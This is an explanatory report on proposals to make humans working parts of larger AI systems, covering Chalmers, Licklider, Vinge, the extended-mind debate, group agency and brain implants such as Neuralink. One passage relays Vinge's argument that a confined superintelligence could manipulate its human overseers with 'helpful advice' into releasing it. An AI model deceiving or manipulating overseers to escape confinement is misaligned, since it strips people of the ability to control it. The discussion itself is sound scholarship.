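# Humans as parts of larger machine-dominated systems

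## Where people might fit once machines surpass them

In writing about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, integration means that people become working parts of a larger system that includes machines more capable than they are. It is one of several possible outcomes if machines come to think better than people do. In the more familiar ones, machines replace people, look after them, or work under their supervision. Computer scientists have discussed integration since 1960, and philosophers, economists and biologists later took it up.

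The question matters most if machines end up far ahead of people. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard reason for expecting this. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines. Its successors would do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the argument into three steps: human-level AI will arrive, then AI beyond the human level, then superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The word is also used more loosely for any system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

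Every step in Chalmers's argument assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents it. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step after it. The last step is the easiest to attack. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, but returns might diminish. A 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. The argument doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone.

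### Chalmers's four options

If superintelligence arrives, Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He argues against the first three mostly by appealing to human self-interest.

Chalmers dismisses extinction briefly as obviously bad for the people who go extinct, though he is less sure about the ethics. Given a choice between improving human beings and creating an objectively better species, he grants that the moral calculation could go either way. Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one of the two groups living inside a virtual world. He expects many people to dislike this as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines and interact with them, but have lower status. Chalmers objects that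 this may not work, because machines would almost certainly run so much faster than people, and that living as inferiors would threaten to make human lives much less significant. He concedes that inferiority looks better if the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be a peer.

These are reasons to want integration, but they don't show that it is possible. The objection about speed may also apply to integration, the option Chalmers favours, because a brain too slow to live alongside a machine may also be too slow to work inside one. In his version, people become superintelligent systems themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by moving their minds onto computers and enhancing them there. He expects that matching the machines will eventually require giving up biology altogether, which would avoid the speed problem. His version of integration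 therefore ends in uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer after copying the brain or replacing it piece by piece.

This report is about living human brains that keep working as parts of a system that does things no human could do. An upload in Chalmers's scheme becomes a superintelligence, but someone whose brain stays biological more likely belongs to one, roughly as an employee belongs to a firm, and may understand little of what the whole system is doing.

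### Neighbouring ideas

Augmentation means raising a person's abilities by adding technology to the person while the biological brain stays in use. Chalmers's list of ways to enhance a brain includes implants that replace or extend its existing mechanisms. It also includes surroundings so sophisticated that brain and environment together form an "extended mind", a term from his earlier work with the philosopher Andy Clark for a mind with literal parts outside the skull. Integration, by contrast, makes the person one component of a larger whole in which machines may do most of the thinking. The same device could serve either purpose. A chip that helps a surgeon recall anatomy augments the surgeon, but if it also feeds the surgeon's judgments into a hospital system that plans every operation, the surgeon has become a component of that system. A combined system is any such unit of humans and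 AI that acts or competes as a whole.

A few writers accept replacement, in which machines take over and no humans remain. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's view that the fate of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that machines more intelligent than people would be an improvement. They counter with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a civilisation of highly intelligent entities might lack consciousness, or have no use for humour, love, friendship and much else that people value for its own sake.

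People might also survive as dependents. In a proposal that Sotala and Yampolskiy trace to the economist Robin Hanson, humanity retires and lives on a small fraction of the world's wealth, much as old people keep their savings even though younger people could in principle band together and take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this would last, since machines might have no reason to keep people of negligible power around. They cite Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but after the internal combustion engine that wage no longer covered their feed. The example is also evidence against integration, because the horses were working parts of the British economy in 1901, and this protected them only while their work paid for their feed.

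People could also supervise an AI from outside, by building it in a sealed environment, examining what it does, and letting out only what they judge safe. Chalmers recommends something like this for early systems, inside virtual worlds, but thinks it hopeless against a superintelligence. People must observe the system to learn anything from it, and a machine that understood human psychology could work out what to show them so that they would release it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

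Supervising a system can be hard to distinguish from being part of it. An employee who approves an AI's decisions seems to be doing both. A rough test is whether the person does some of the system's thinking or only monitors it and can shut it off.

### Three scales

Integration could happen at the scale of a single brain, a team or firm, or a whole civilisation, and Vinge's essay has an example of each. At the smallest scale, interfaces between computers and their users become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. For teams, he suggested treating a group of people on a local network as a "combination organism" and writing procedural rules to keep the group focused and use its members' expertise without their egos getting in the way. He warned that in a political meeting the same software would just enforce the power of whoever made the rules. At the largest scale,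 computer networks "wake up" together with the people who use them.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that social systems of many minds always outmatch individual ones. He therefore thinks a stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from improving the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that AIs can be spread over a network too. AIs able to copy themselves and communicate perfectly could come to make up most of the global brain, and then act in ways that its other members never agreed to. A global brain is still possible on this view, but we can't assume that people would be the main part of it.

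An argument that works at one scale can fail at another. A wired brain joins nerve tissue to circuits, so what a person can contribute may depend entirely on the speed and precision of the connection. A firm joins whole people through conversation, documents and rules, and already gets useful work from members who are slow and know only a fraction of what is going on. Unlike a firm, a civilisation includes people who never chose to join.

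### Licklider and Vinge

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would soon form a partnership as close as that between the fig tree and the one species of insect that pollinates it. The tree can reproduce only with the insect's help, and the insect's larvae live inside the fig and depend on it for food. Licklider hoped that people and computers together would think as no human brain had thought before.

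Licklider excluded two kinds of system from what he called symbiosis. In older machine systems, the operator supplied all the initiative and direction, and the equipment only extended the operator's arm or eye. In the large computer-centred control systems of his day, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He wrote that they were there "more to help than to be helped". The definition of integration used here would include these later systems, so it implies little about the standing of the humans in them.

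Licklider's evidence for a real partnership came from a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting figures. Once he spent several hours putting six experiments on speech intelligibility into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He suggested that computers could take over the clerical part, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program had provided for. He admitted that one subject, himself, was a poor sample. More seriously, his division of labour rested on what computers could not do in 1960, when they followed fixed programs and halted at anything unforeseen.

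Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only "a fairly long interim" for the partnership between people and computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might turn out to be ten or five hundred. He also qualified his claim that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

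Vinge, writing a generation later, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He did not believe anyone could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban in one place only ensures that somebody else gets there first. But he argued that people could influence how it came about, and he wanted more attention paid to "intelligence amplification", meaning better interfaces and networks for humans. He thought this would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people. For instance, he proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments to find out what a player could add to a program that already beat almost everyone.

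He also offered a precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive life made of growing crystals. The precedent is only partly encouraging for humans, because they would be in the position of the crystals, which biological life later dispensed with in that theory.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was a clearly safer approach, but he did not. Amplifying individuals would create what one of his informal reviewers considered a rather sinister elite. Humans have also evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with a human core. In his best case, people become their own successors, and those who prefer to stay unaltered are treated kindly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters. In his worst case, minds of roughly human ability survive as components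 of larger ones, some so single-mindedly devoted to their task that a person like that would now be in a mental hospital. He thought these components need not be flesh-and-blood humans. He conceded that the best case, in which minds merge and copy pieces of themselves, looks from one angle a lot like the worst.

Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses to the danger from AI, along with regulation and confinement.

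### The question in late 2026

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of machine-checkable code (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). But AI has not passed people at everything. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular tasks of their own research organisation, and the two leading models averaged 65%. In Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models met the organisation's standard for employees. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described one of the newest models as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though still well behind in some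 areas.

Licklider's interim has not quite ended, so people can ask what should come after it while they still have some say. Whether integration would be worth having depends on three things.

One question is whether the human part would contribute anything. The control-room operators Licklider described had work only because engineers had not yet automated it, and a role of that kind lasts only until engineers automate the work.

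Another question is whether the human part's values would influence the whole system. Chalmers thinks that systems built from human minds could lead to a world that broadly conforms to human values, with imperfections that people at least understand. But a component can work hard for a system whose goals come from elsewhere, as Vinge's dedicated minds do.

The last question is whether the people in the system could refuse or leave. Neither the fig tree nor the insect that pollinates it can leave, but each needs the other. People who depended on a system that no longer needed them would be in a weaker position than either.

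## What makes something part of a larger thinking system

People can be connected to a thinking system without being part of it. For example, neither a novelist whose books were used to train a chatbot nor a cook who asks it for a recipe seems to be a component of it. Asking who does some of the system's thinking doesn't settle who is part of it, because the answer depends on where the system ends. Philosophers have argued about that boundary since the late 1990s, mostly using the example of a man who relies on a notebook to remember things.

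### Otto and his notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as thinking, it is hard to see why the button's work doesn't. Pointing out that the implant is inside the skull doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether being inside the skull matters.

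Their general rule, later known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and goes too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, which would make the notebook part of his mind. They add a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The two men are physically identical from the skin inwards, but they walk to different streets, and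 the simplest explanation is that they have different beliefs.

Not everything a person consults qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he accepts it automatically, and it is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether past acceptance is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most users, but that other people could meet them. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might hold some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, has since applied the idea to institutions.

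Clark also applies this idea to AI. In an interview quoted on Stephen Downes's website, he expects people to "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." He counts outside information as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. New Scientist reports his worry that power cuts or cyberattacks could then take away something people think with. Smart (2017) had already noticed this weakness in phones in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*. Unlike Otto, who carries his information in his pocket, a phone user often carries only the means of reaching it.

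The condition of automatic trust is harder to apply to AI. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, a chatbot is not part of the mind of someone who checks its every answer. Trusting it without checking, however, means accepting whatever the company behind it has put there. The condition of past acceptance is just as hard to apply, because the text didn't exist until the person asked for it. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses further risks of using generative AI in creative work such as drawing and writing, including loss of authenticity and the atrophy of creative skill.

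### Coupling and being a part

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that interacting with a thing, however closely, doesn't make you part of it. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that can do sums because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves make muscles contract but aren't part of them. An earlier paper of theirs, which Aizawa quotes in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), gives the example of a kidney. The heart pumps blood to the kidney and the size of the vessels affects its work, but the filtering happens only in the kidney.

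Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a mind depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking requires "non-derived content", meaning states that are about something without anyone having agreed on what they mean. The ink in Otto's notebook is about 53rd Street only because people share conventions for reading it. They also argue that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while DVD players can't, because brains process information differently from gadgets. That contrast is weaker now, since their list of gadgets included personal computers and mobile phones, which can now do both, though perhaps still on different principles from those of brains. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

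According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, it is hard to show that Clark and Chalmers simply confused the two relations. They argued that the sentence in Otto's notebook plays the role of a belief, which is more than being coupled to Otto. Critics can still answer that this shows only an "embedded" mind, in which all the thinking happens in the head and the surroundings make it easier, as paper does for long division. Clark replies, in a passage Aizawa quotes, that it makes almost no sense to call a pencil or even a neuron "cognitive" by itself. Aizawa asks in return whether it makes no sense to call the left half of the brain cognitive. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that there is a fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads only across a system that, as a whole, takes responsibility for what it means.

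Much of this dispute is irrelevant when the proposed part is a person, because a human brain already has whatever inner nature Adams and Aizawa require. But their warning about coupling still applies, because a person can think next to a machine, and even affect it, without contributing to the machine's thinking.

### A test that runs both ways

If everything that affects a system were part of it, almost nothing would fall outside, a problem philosophers call "cognitive bloat". In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion*, Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) defend a test based on how scientists find the components of a mechanism. Researchers change the state of the candidate part and see whether what the whole system does changes. They then change what the whole system does, usually by setting it to work, and see whether the state of the part changes. If both changes occur,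 and the candidate lies within the system in space and time, there is good evidence that it is a component and not just a background condition. A candidate that fails the test may still be a component, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Their example is a swimming fish. Some fish get extra thrust from the whirls of water their tails leave behind, which raises the question of whether the whirls are part of the fish's propulsion system. Biologists who filmed the wakes of swimming fish found that black surfperch shed rings of water that pointed downstream and pushed the fish forward, while bluegill sunfish shed sideways rings that contributed little thrust. When other researchers created whirls in the water, the fish held their pace with less muscular effort. The whirls count as a component of the system because they and the fish's swimming affect each other.

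The philosophers Baumgartner and Wilutzky object that nobody can change a whole without also directly changing some of its parts, because a whole consists of its parts. On that reasoning, the test couldn't even show that neurons are part of the mind. Gillett and colleagues reply that no real experimenter acts on every component at once. The biologists, for example, got the fish to swim and then watched the wake. With this reply, the test still works as a way of gathering evidence, but the question of what makes something a component remains open.

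The test suggests defining a person as part of a thinking system, for a given task, if the person's thinking about the task helps determine the system's result and the system draws on that thinking when it takes up the task. The link must also be ongoing, like Otto's with his notebook, so a single phone call to a stranger doesn't make the stranger part of the system.

Suppliers, residents, passengers and users don't qualify as parts of a larger thinking system. A novelist whose books changed what a chatbot writes is a supplier, and does none of the thinking when the chatbot runs. Residents live under a system's decisions, as drivers do in a city where software times the traffic lights. The software reacts to their cars, but what they think about traffic doesn't affect it. Passengers hand over a goal and wait for the result, like savers whose pensions a machine invests. Users set a task and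 collect the answer, but the machine does the thinking in between.

The line between users and parts is blurry. A user who spends an afternoon correcting a machine's drafts and rethinking the argument in response passes the test in both directions. That user is part of a system that includes the machine, but is not part of the machine itself.

### A person as the notebook

Clark has held that the human organism stays at the core of extended thinking, even when that thinking relies on things outside the body. Smart describes the reverse, which he calls "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine runs the process and people serve as components. This is possible because online systems can reach people through the same devices that people use to reach them. His review describes VizWiz, a system that lets blind people photograph what is in front of them and get a description from strangers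 almost at once. If a program took the blind person's place, the strangers would be seeing on the program's behalf.

Under Otto's conditions, a person would count as a machine's notebook only if the machine routinely consulted them, got an answer easily, and acted on it without checking. Few individuals would meet all these conditions, since people sleep and quit, and a careful engineer asks several people the same question and compares their answers. A large pool of workers meets the conditions much better, so the notebook would be the pool, and each worker would be part of it.

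Smart expects critics to object that machines don't think, so there is no thinking to extend, or that people are unsuited to extending it. He answers the second objection by arguing that the internet is so much a part of daily life that a machine can treat society as a more or less constantly available resource. *GPT is all you need* goes further and proposes a "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence distributed over people and AI systems, with human minds as "irreplaceable components". But the definition of a part doesn't require it to be irreplaceable. Otto, for example, could copy his notes into a new notebook and throw the old one away.

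### Groups that judge

The larger system may also be an organisation with no machine at its centre. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) counts an entity as an agent if it has beliefs of some kind about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. He argues that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Social scientists can't explain what a firm or a state does without treating it as an agent, and when our best explanations require something, we have provisional grounds to think it is real. The pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, since treating them as one would explain nothing. Workers on strike don't form one either, since they cooperate but remain separate agents.

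List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. If so, a firm is already an artificial agent before it brings in AI systems, and they change only what it is made of. Philosophers have started to ask what follows for responsibility. At the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop, David Storrs-Fox spoke on whether a mixed human-AI group can be blameworthy.

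A group's judgment can differ from that of its members. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss. With three employees, the votes might fall like this:

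| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three workers thinks a different condition fails, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of them accept each condition. If the company votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it gives up the pay rise against the judgment of every member. If it votes directly on the sacrifice, it keeps the pay rise, even though a majority accepts each condition for giving it up. List and Pettit use the term "discursive dilemma" for this problem, in which a group sometimes can't both follow its members on every question and be consistent.

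They also prove that no voting rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, count all members equally, and treat every statement alike. Under such a rule, the group's verdict on a statement depends only on how many members accept it. Suppose a court of three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. Two judges therefore accept "valid contract", two accept "breach", and two accept "not liable". Because each statement has the same number of votes, the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because a court that rejects "not liable" has to find the defendant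 liable, which requires the contract and the breach it has just rejected.

The same thing can happen over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes may commit it to an answer that most members reject.

None of this proves that groups have minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the dilemma empirically and found no gap between the attitudes of groups and their members. On that view, the dilemma is a problem about designing institutions. Members can also vote strategically. Worker 1 could block the sacrifice by falsely denying that the danger is serious, and the company's official view of the danger would then reflect a tactic. Either way, the workers are parts of the system that decides, because their votes settle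 the outcome and the decision makes them think about it.

### Whether a country could be conscious

A group could have beliefs and goals in List's sense without feeling anything. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who hold that minds are wholly physical, should accept that a group could also be conscious. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, since rabbits are biologically much like us. They would probably also accept that aliens who behaved like us but had very different bodies were conscious, and to refuse would be "Earthly chauvinism". If a very different body doesn't rule out consciousness, being spread out in space shouldn't either. A conscious group wouldn't have to be especially clever, since rabbits aren't. The United States, with people among its parts, then looks like a candidate. In *New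 Paper in Draft* (2012), Schwitzgebel points out that it responds to its environment and reports on and criticizes itself.

Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the United States is conscious. A reader could accept that conclusion, give up materialism, look for a relevant difference between countries and animals, or lose faith in this style of metaphysics. Kammerer takes the third option in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). His principle would rule out consciousness in a group whose mind-like behaviour depends on its members' thoughts about the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude all real groups. He also finds it odd that the principle makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

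Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can extend into notebooks, but both are sceptical that consciousness extends outside the head. Sceptics often say that external links carry too little information to sustain it. The same worry applies to a country, whose people are joined mostly by speech and writing. Even if the whole were conscious, its parts needn't share the experience, just as a neuron in a happy brain isn't happy.

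### Four cases

Whether someone is part of a thinking system can only be judged for a particular system and task. A worker who labels pictures of pedestrians to train a self-driving car affects how the car drives, but does none of the thinking when the car meets a pedestrian. The worker is therefore a supplier to the car rather than a part of it. If the car instead sends unclear pictures to an operator and waits for an answer, the operator is part of it. The labeller may still be part of the company's training operation, which is a different system with a different task.

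A human who must approve an AI's decisions is part of the larger thinking system only if what they think can affect the result. Someone who would sign anything doesn't meet this condition, even though the AI can't act without their signature and sends them a file to read for every decision. An approver who has never refused may still meet it, because the AI may never have proposed anything bad, or may have learned what gets approved. An auditor could find out by slipping in some terrible proposals and checking whether the approver rejects them.

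On election day, voters are parts of the system that chooses a government, because they think about the question the state asks and their answers make up the result. Each voter has almost no influence, since changing one vote hardly ever changes the winner. Between elections, most citizens are closer to residents. Children are residents throughout, though they may still get more from the state than many voters do.

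A tenant gives an AI agent a maximum rent to negotiate with, goes to bed, and signs the lease in the morning. The price limit shaped every offer, but the tenant did none of the bargaining and wasn't part of the system that did it. If the agent had woken the tenant to ask whether a lower rent was worth a longer lease, the tenant would have been part of that system until they answered. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the agent might even count as part of the tenant's mind if the tenant relied on it and trusted it enough.

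### Part, influence and benefit

Being part of a system, having influence over it and benefiting from it are separate things. The sleeping tenant had influence without being a part. A voter is a part but has almost no influence, and a saver whose pension grows while a machine invests it may benefit without being a part. The three workers were all parts, and each could have changed the outcome, but the vote on conditions gave them a result that none of them thought right.

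Arguments for integration often need to show that humans would be part of the system, that they would influence it, and that it would treat them well. Each claim needs its own support. A future system could contain human brains without being steered by them, just as mitochondria power an animal's cells without steering the animal. Influence doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Otto's notebook determines which street he walks to, but he has no reason to do anything for its sake, because it has no interests. People do have interests, so anyone who proposes to make them parts of a larger system has to explain what would make it serve those interests.

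## Connecting brains to machines

The most literal way to make a person part of a larger thinking system is to connect their brain to it. That takes a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Paralysed people already use such devices to move a cursor or produce words. Supporters of integration want a much closer connection, in which a person's brain works with a machine or another person's brain the way its own regions work with one another.

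### Joining two brains

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two minds might merge. The two halves of the brain are connected by the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola think that cutting it leaves two conscious minds in one head, each with its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. They reason that connecting two people's brains with enough fibres should therefore create one conscious mind that could draw on everything either person knew. Cutting the link later would leave two minds again, and neither could access the other's memory.

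Their example of why people might want to join minds is an economist joined to a physicist. A pattern in economics may resemble one in physics so subtly that only someone who knew both subjects deeply would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to suspect that the effort was worthwhile, whereas a joined mind could notice the resemblance without suspecting it beforehand.

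Sotala and Valpola guess that a merger would need at least millions of connections. The implants they could cite in 2012 had far fewer. A device that let a person control a robotic hand had 96 electrodes, and the cochlear implants that help deaf people hear had 16 to 22. Sotala and Valpola called the rest a matter of scaling up. That was optimistic, since even a million connections would be a ten-thousandfold increase over 96, and wires take up room that brain tissue needs.

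Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible way round this. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. So far this is a patent, not a working device. Some evidence suggests that added tissue can connect to an existing brain. Cottier's *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds* reports that human brain tissue grafted into mice formed active circuits with the mice's brains.

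### An artificial extension of the cortex

Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain supports only one focus of conscious attention, so two directly connected brains would probably have just one between them. They therefore prefer to give each person an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain the way the brain's own regions work with one another, and then to connect the exocortices. This might allow several trains of thought to run at once over a shared memory.

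For engineers to connect a brain to a machine, the cortex would have to be fairly uniform. Sotala and Valpola argue that it processes nearly everything with variations of a single general algorithm, so engineers wouldn't need to decode hundreds of different algorithms first. In experiments on young animals, researchers rerouted fibres from the eyes to the area that normally handles sound, and that area developed visual representations. Mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment gained richer colour vision, because their cortex made sense of the new signals. Even adult humans can adapt. When a display on the tongue turns pictures into touch, people at first feel a tickle and later experience something like seeing.

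Other evidence is less encouraging. An adult who loses the brain area that handles colour stays colour-blind, while a young child with the same damage probably would not. Sotala and Valpola attribute this to brain areas specialising with age rather than using different algorithms. But most people who got an exocortex would presumably be adults, so the exocortex might have to do most of the adapting. They suggest adding unspecialised areas to it over time. They also admit that neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

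The exocortex would also have to take part in attention. Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory called biased competition, in which each area of the cortex forms rival interpretations of its input and signals from other areas help decide which one wins. Suppose someone sees a blurry shape at dusk and hears a bark. The areas that process sound favour "dog", so the visual areas settle on a dog instead of a bush. Soon much of the cortex represents the dog, and this shared representation is what the theory means by attention. An exocortex would belong to the same mind if it followed these rules and had enough connections for each side to influence which interpretation wins in the other.

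Once connected, the brain and the exocortex would have to learn from experience what each other's signals predict, as neighbouring areas of cortex do. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, about as long as learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury. They see a first step in an experiment in which rats with electrodes in both areas learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex using feedback that the researchers fed into their visual cortex.

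Finally, they assume that memories could move into the new hardware. The brain already forms long-term memories in the hippocampus and gradually consolidates them in the cortex without the person noticing. An exocortex could therefore take over piece by piece as an ageing brain failed, until the person had become an upload, although that would also require replacements for the regions outside the cortex. If Sotala and Valpola are right that people wouldn't feel the transfer, they couldn't tell by introspection how much of their thinking the machine had taken over.

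### Communication, shared memory, one mind

The loosest connection they describe would only improve communication. If exocortices had a standard interface, strangers could connect immediately, much as two people who have both learned English can talk when they first meet. These strangers could send each other tastes, images or whole episodes without putting them into words.

A closer connection would let people share memories, so that one person could receive another's knowledge while keeping their own way of thinking. A teacher might pass knowledge to a student this way. Sotala and Valpola don't know whether memories could be copied without also copying preferences and goals.

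In the most extreme case, Albert and Bob become a single mind, "Albob", who remembers being both. Theories of personal identity differ on whether Albob is Albert, Bob, both or somebody new. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone into such a merger would be murder, and whether there is a point after which the two could no longer separate safely.

These arrangements make people parts of a larger system to different extents. If one person copies another's memories, the person copied is a supplier, like the novelist whose books helped train a chatbot. Two people who solve a problem over a live link are both parts of the system that solves it. After a full merger, there may no longer be separate people who could be parts of a system.

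An exocortex is a machine, so the same method could in principle connect a person to an AI. The AI would have to compete and cooperate with the cortex through the cortex's own mechanisms, which is much harder than exchanging messages with it.

### Musk and Altman

The people building brain interfaces give simpler reasons for wanting them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said that "we have a bandwidth problem", because communicating through the fingers is too slow. On this view, people have plenty to say to machines but their bodies slow them down, and a direct connection to the brain would let them keep up.

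Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. He considered a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because people and machines would then be one team whose members cared about one another. Otherwise, he wrote, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

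Altman's argument is about shared interests, which a physical connection between a brain and a machine doesn't provide. Members of one team can still compete for the same thing, as candidates for party leader do. He also used "merge" very loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones that tell people what to do and feeds that determine how they feel, and he counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one form of it. Most people in those situations use a system but do none of its thinking. He also said he found the algorithms very hard to resist, which makes them an odd model for a team that looks after its members.

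His public emphasis has since changed. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with a newer statement in which he wrote that he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. But he also co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains to computers on a large scale.

### Neuralink's patients

On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story by Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, describes the operation. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016 and used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When he thinks about where the cursor should go, the implant picks up the brain activity and software moves the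 cursor there. In a testimonial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, he says the implant helped him find work.

Arbaugh's implant gives him another way to use a computer. When he plays chess, he chooses each move without the computer's help, and the implant relays it to the screen. That is less than Vance suggests when he describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain, as part of what people in Silicon Valley call the Merge.

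By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech, may be eligible. The regulator has not approved the implant.

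Neuralink also lists an active trial aimed at decoding words for people with severe speech impairment. Its vision trial in people has not started yet, but the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat called Kaya.

### Merge Labs and ultrasound

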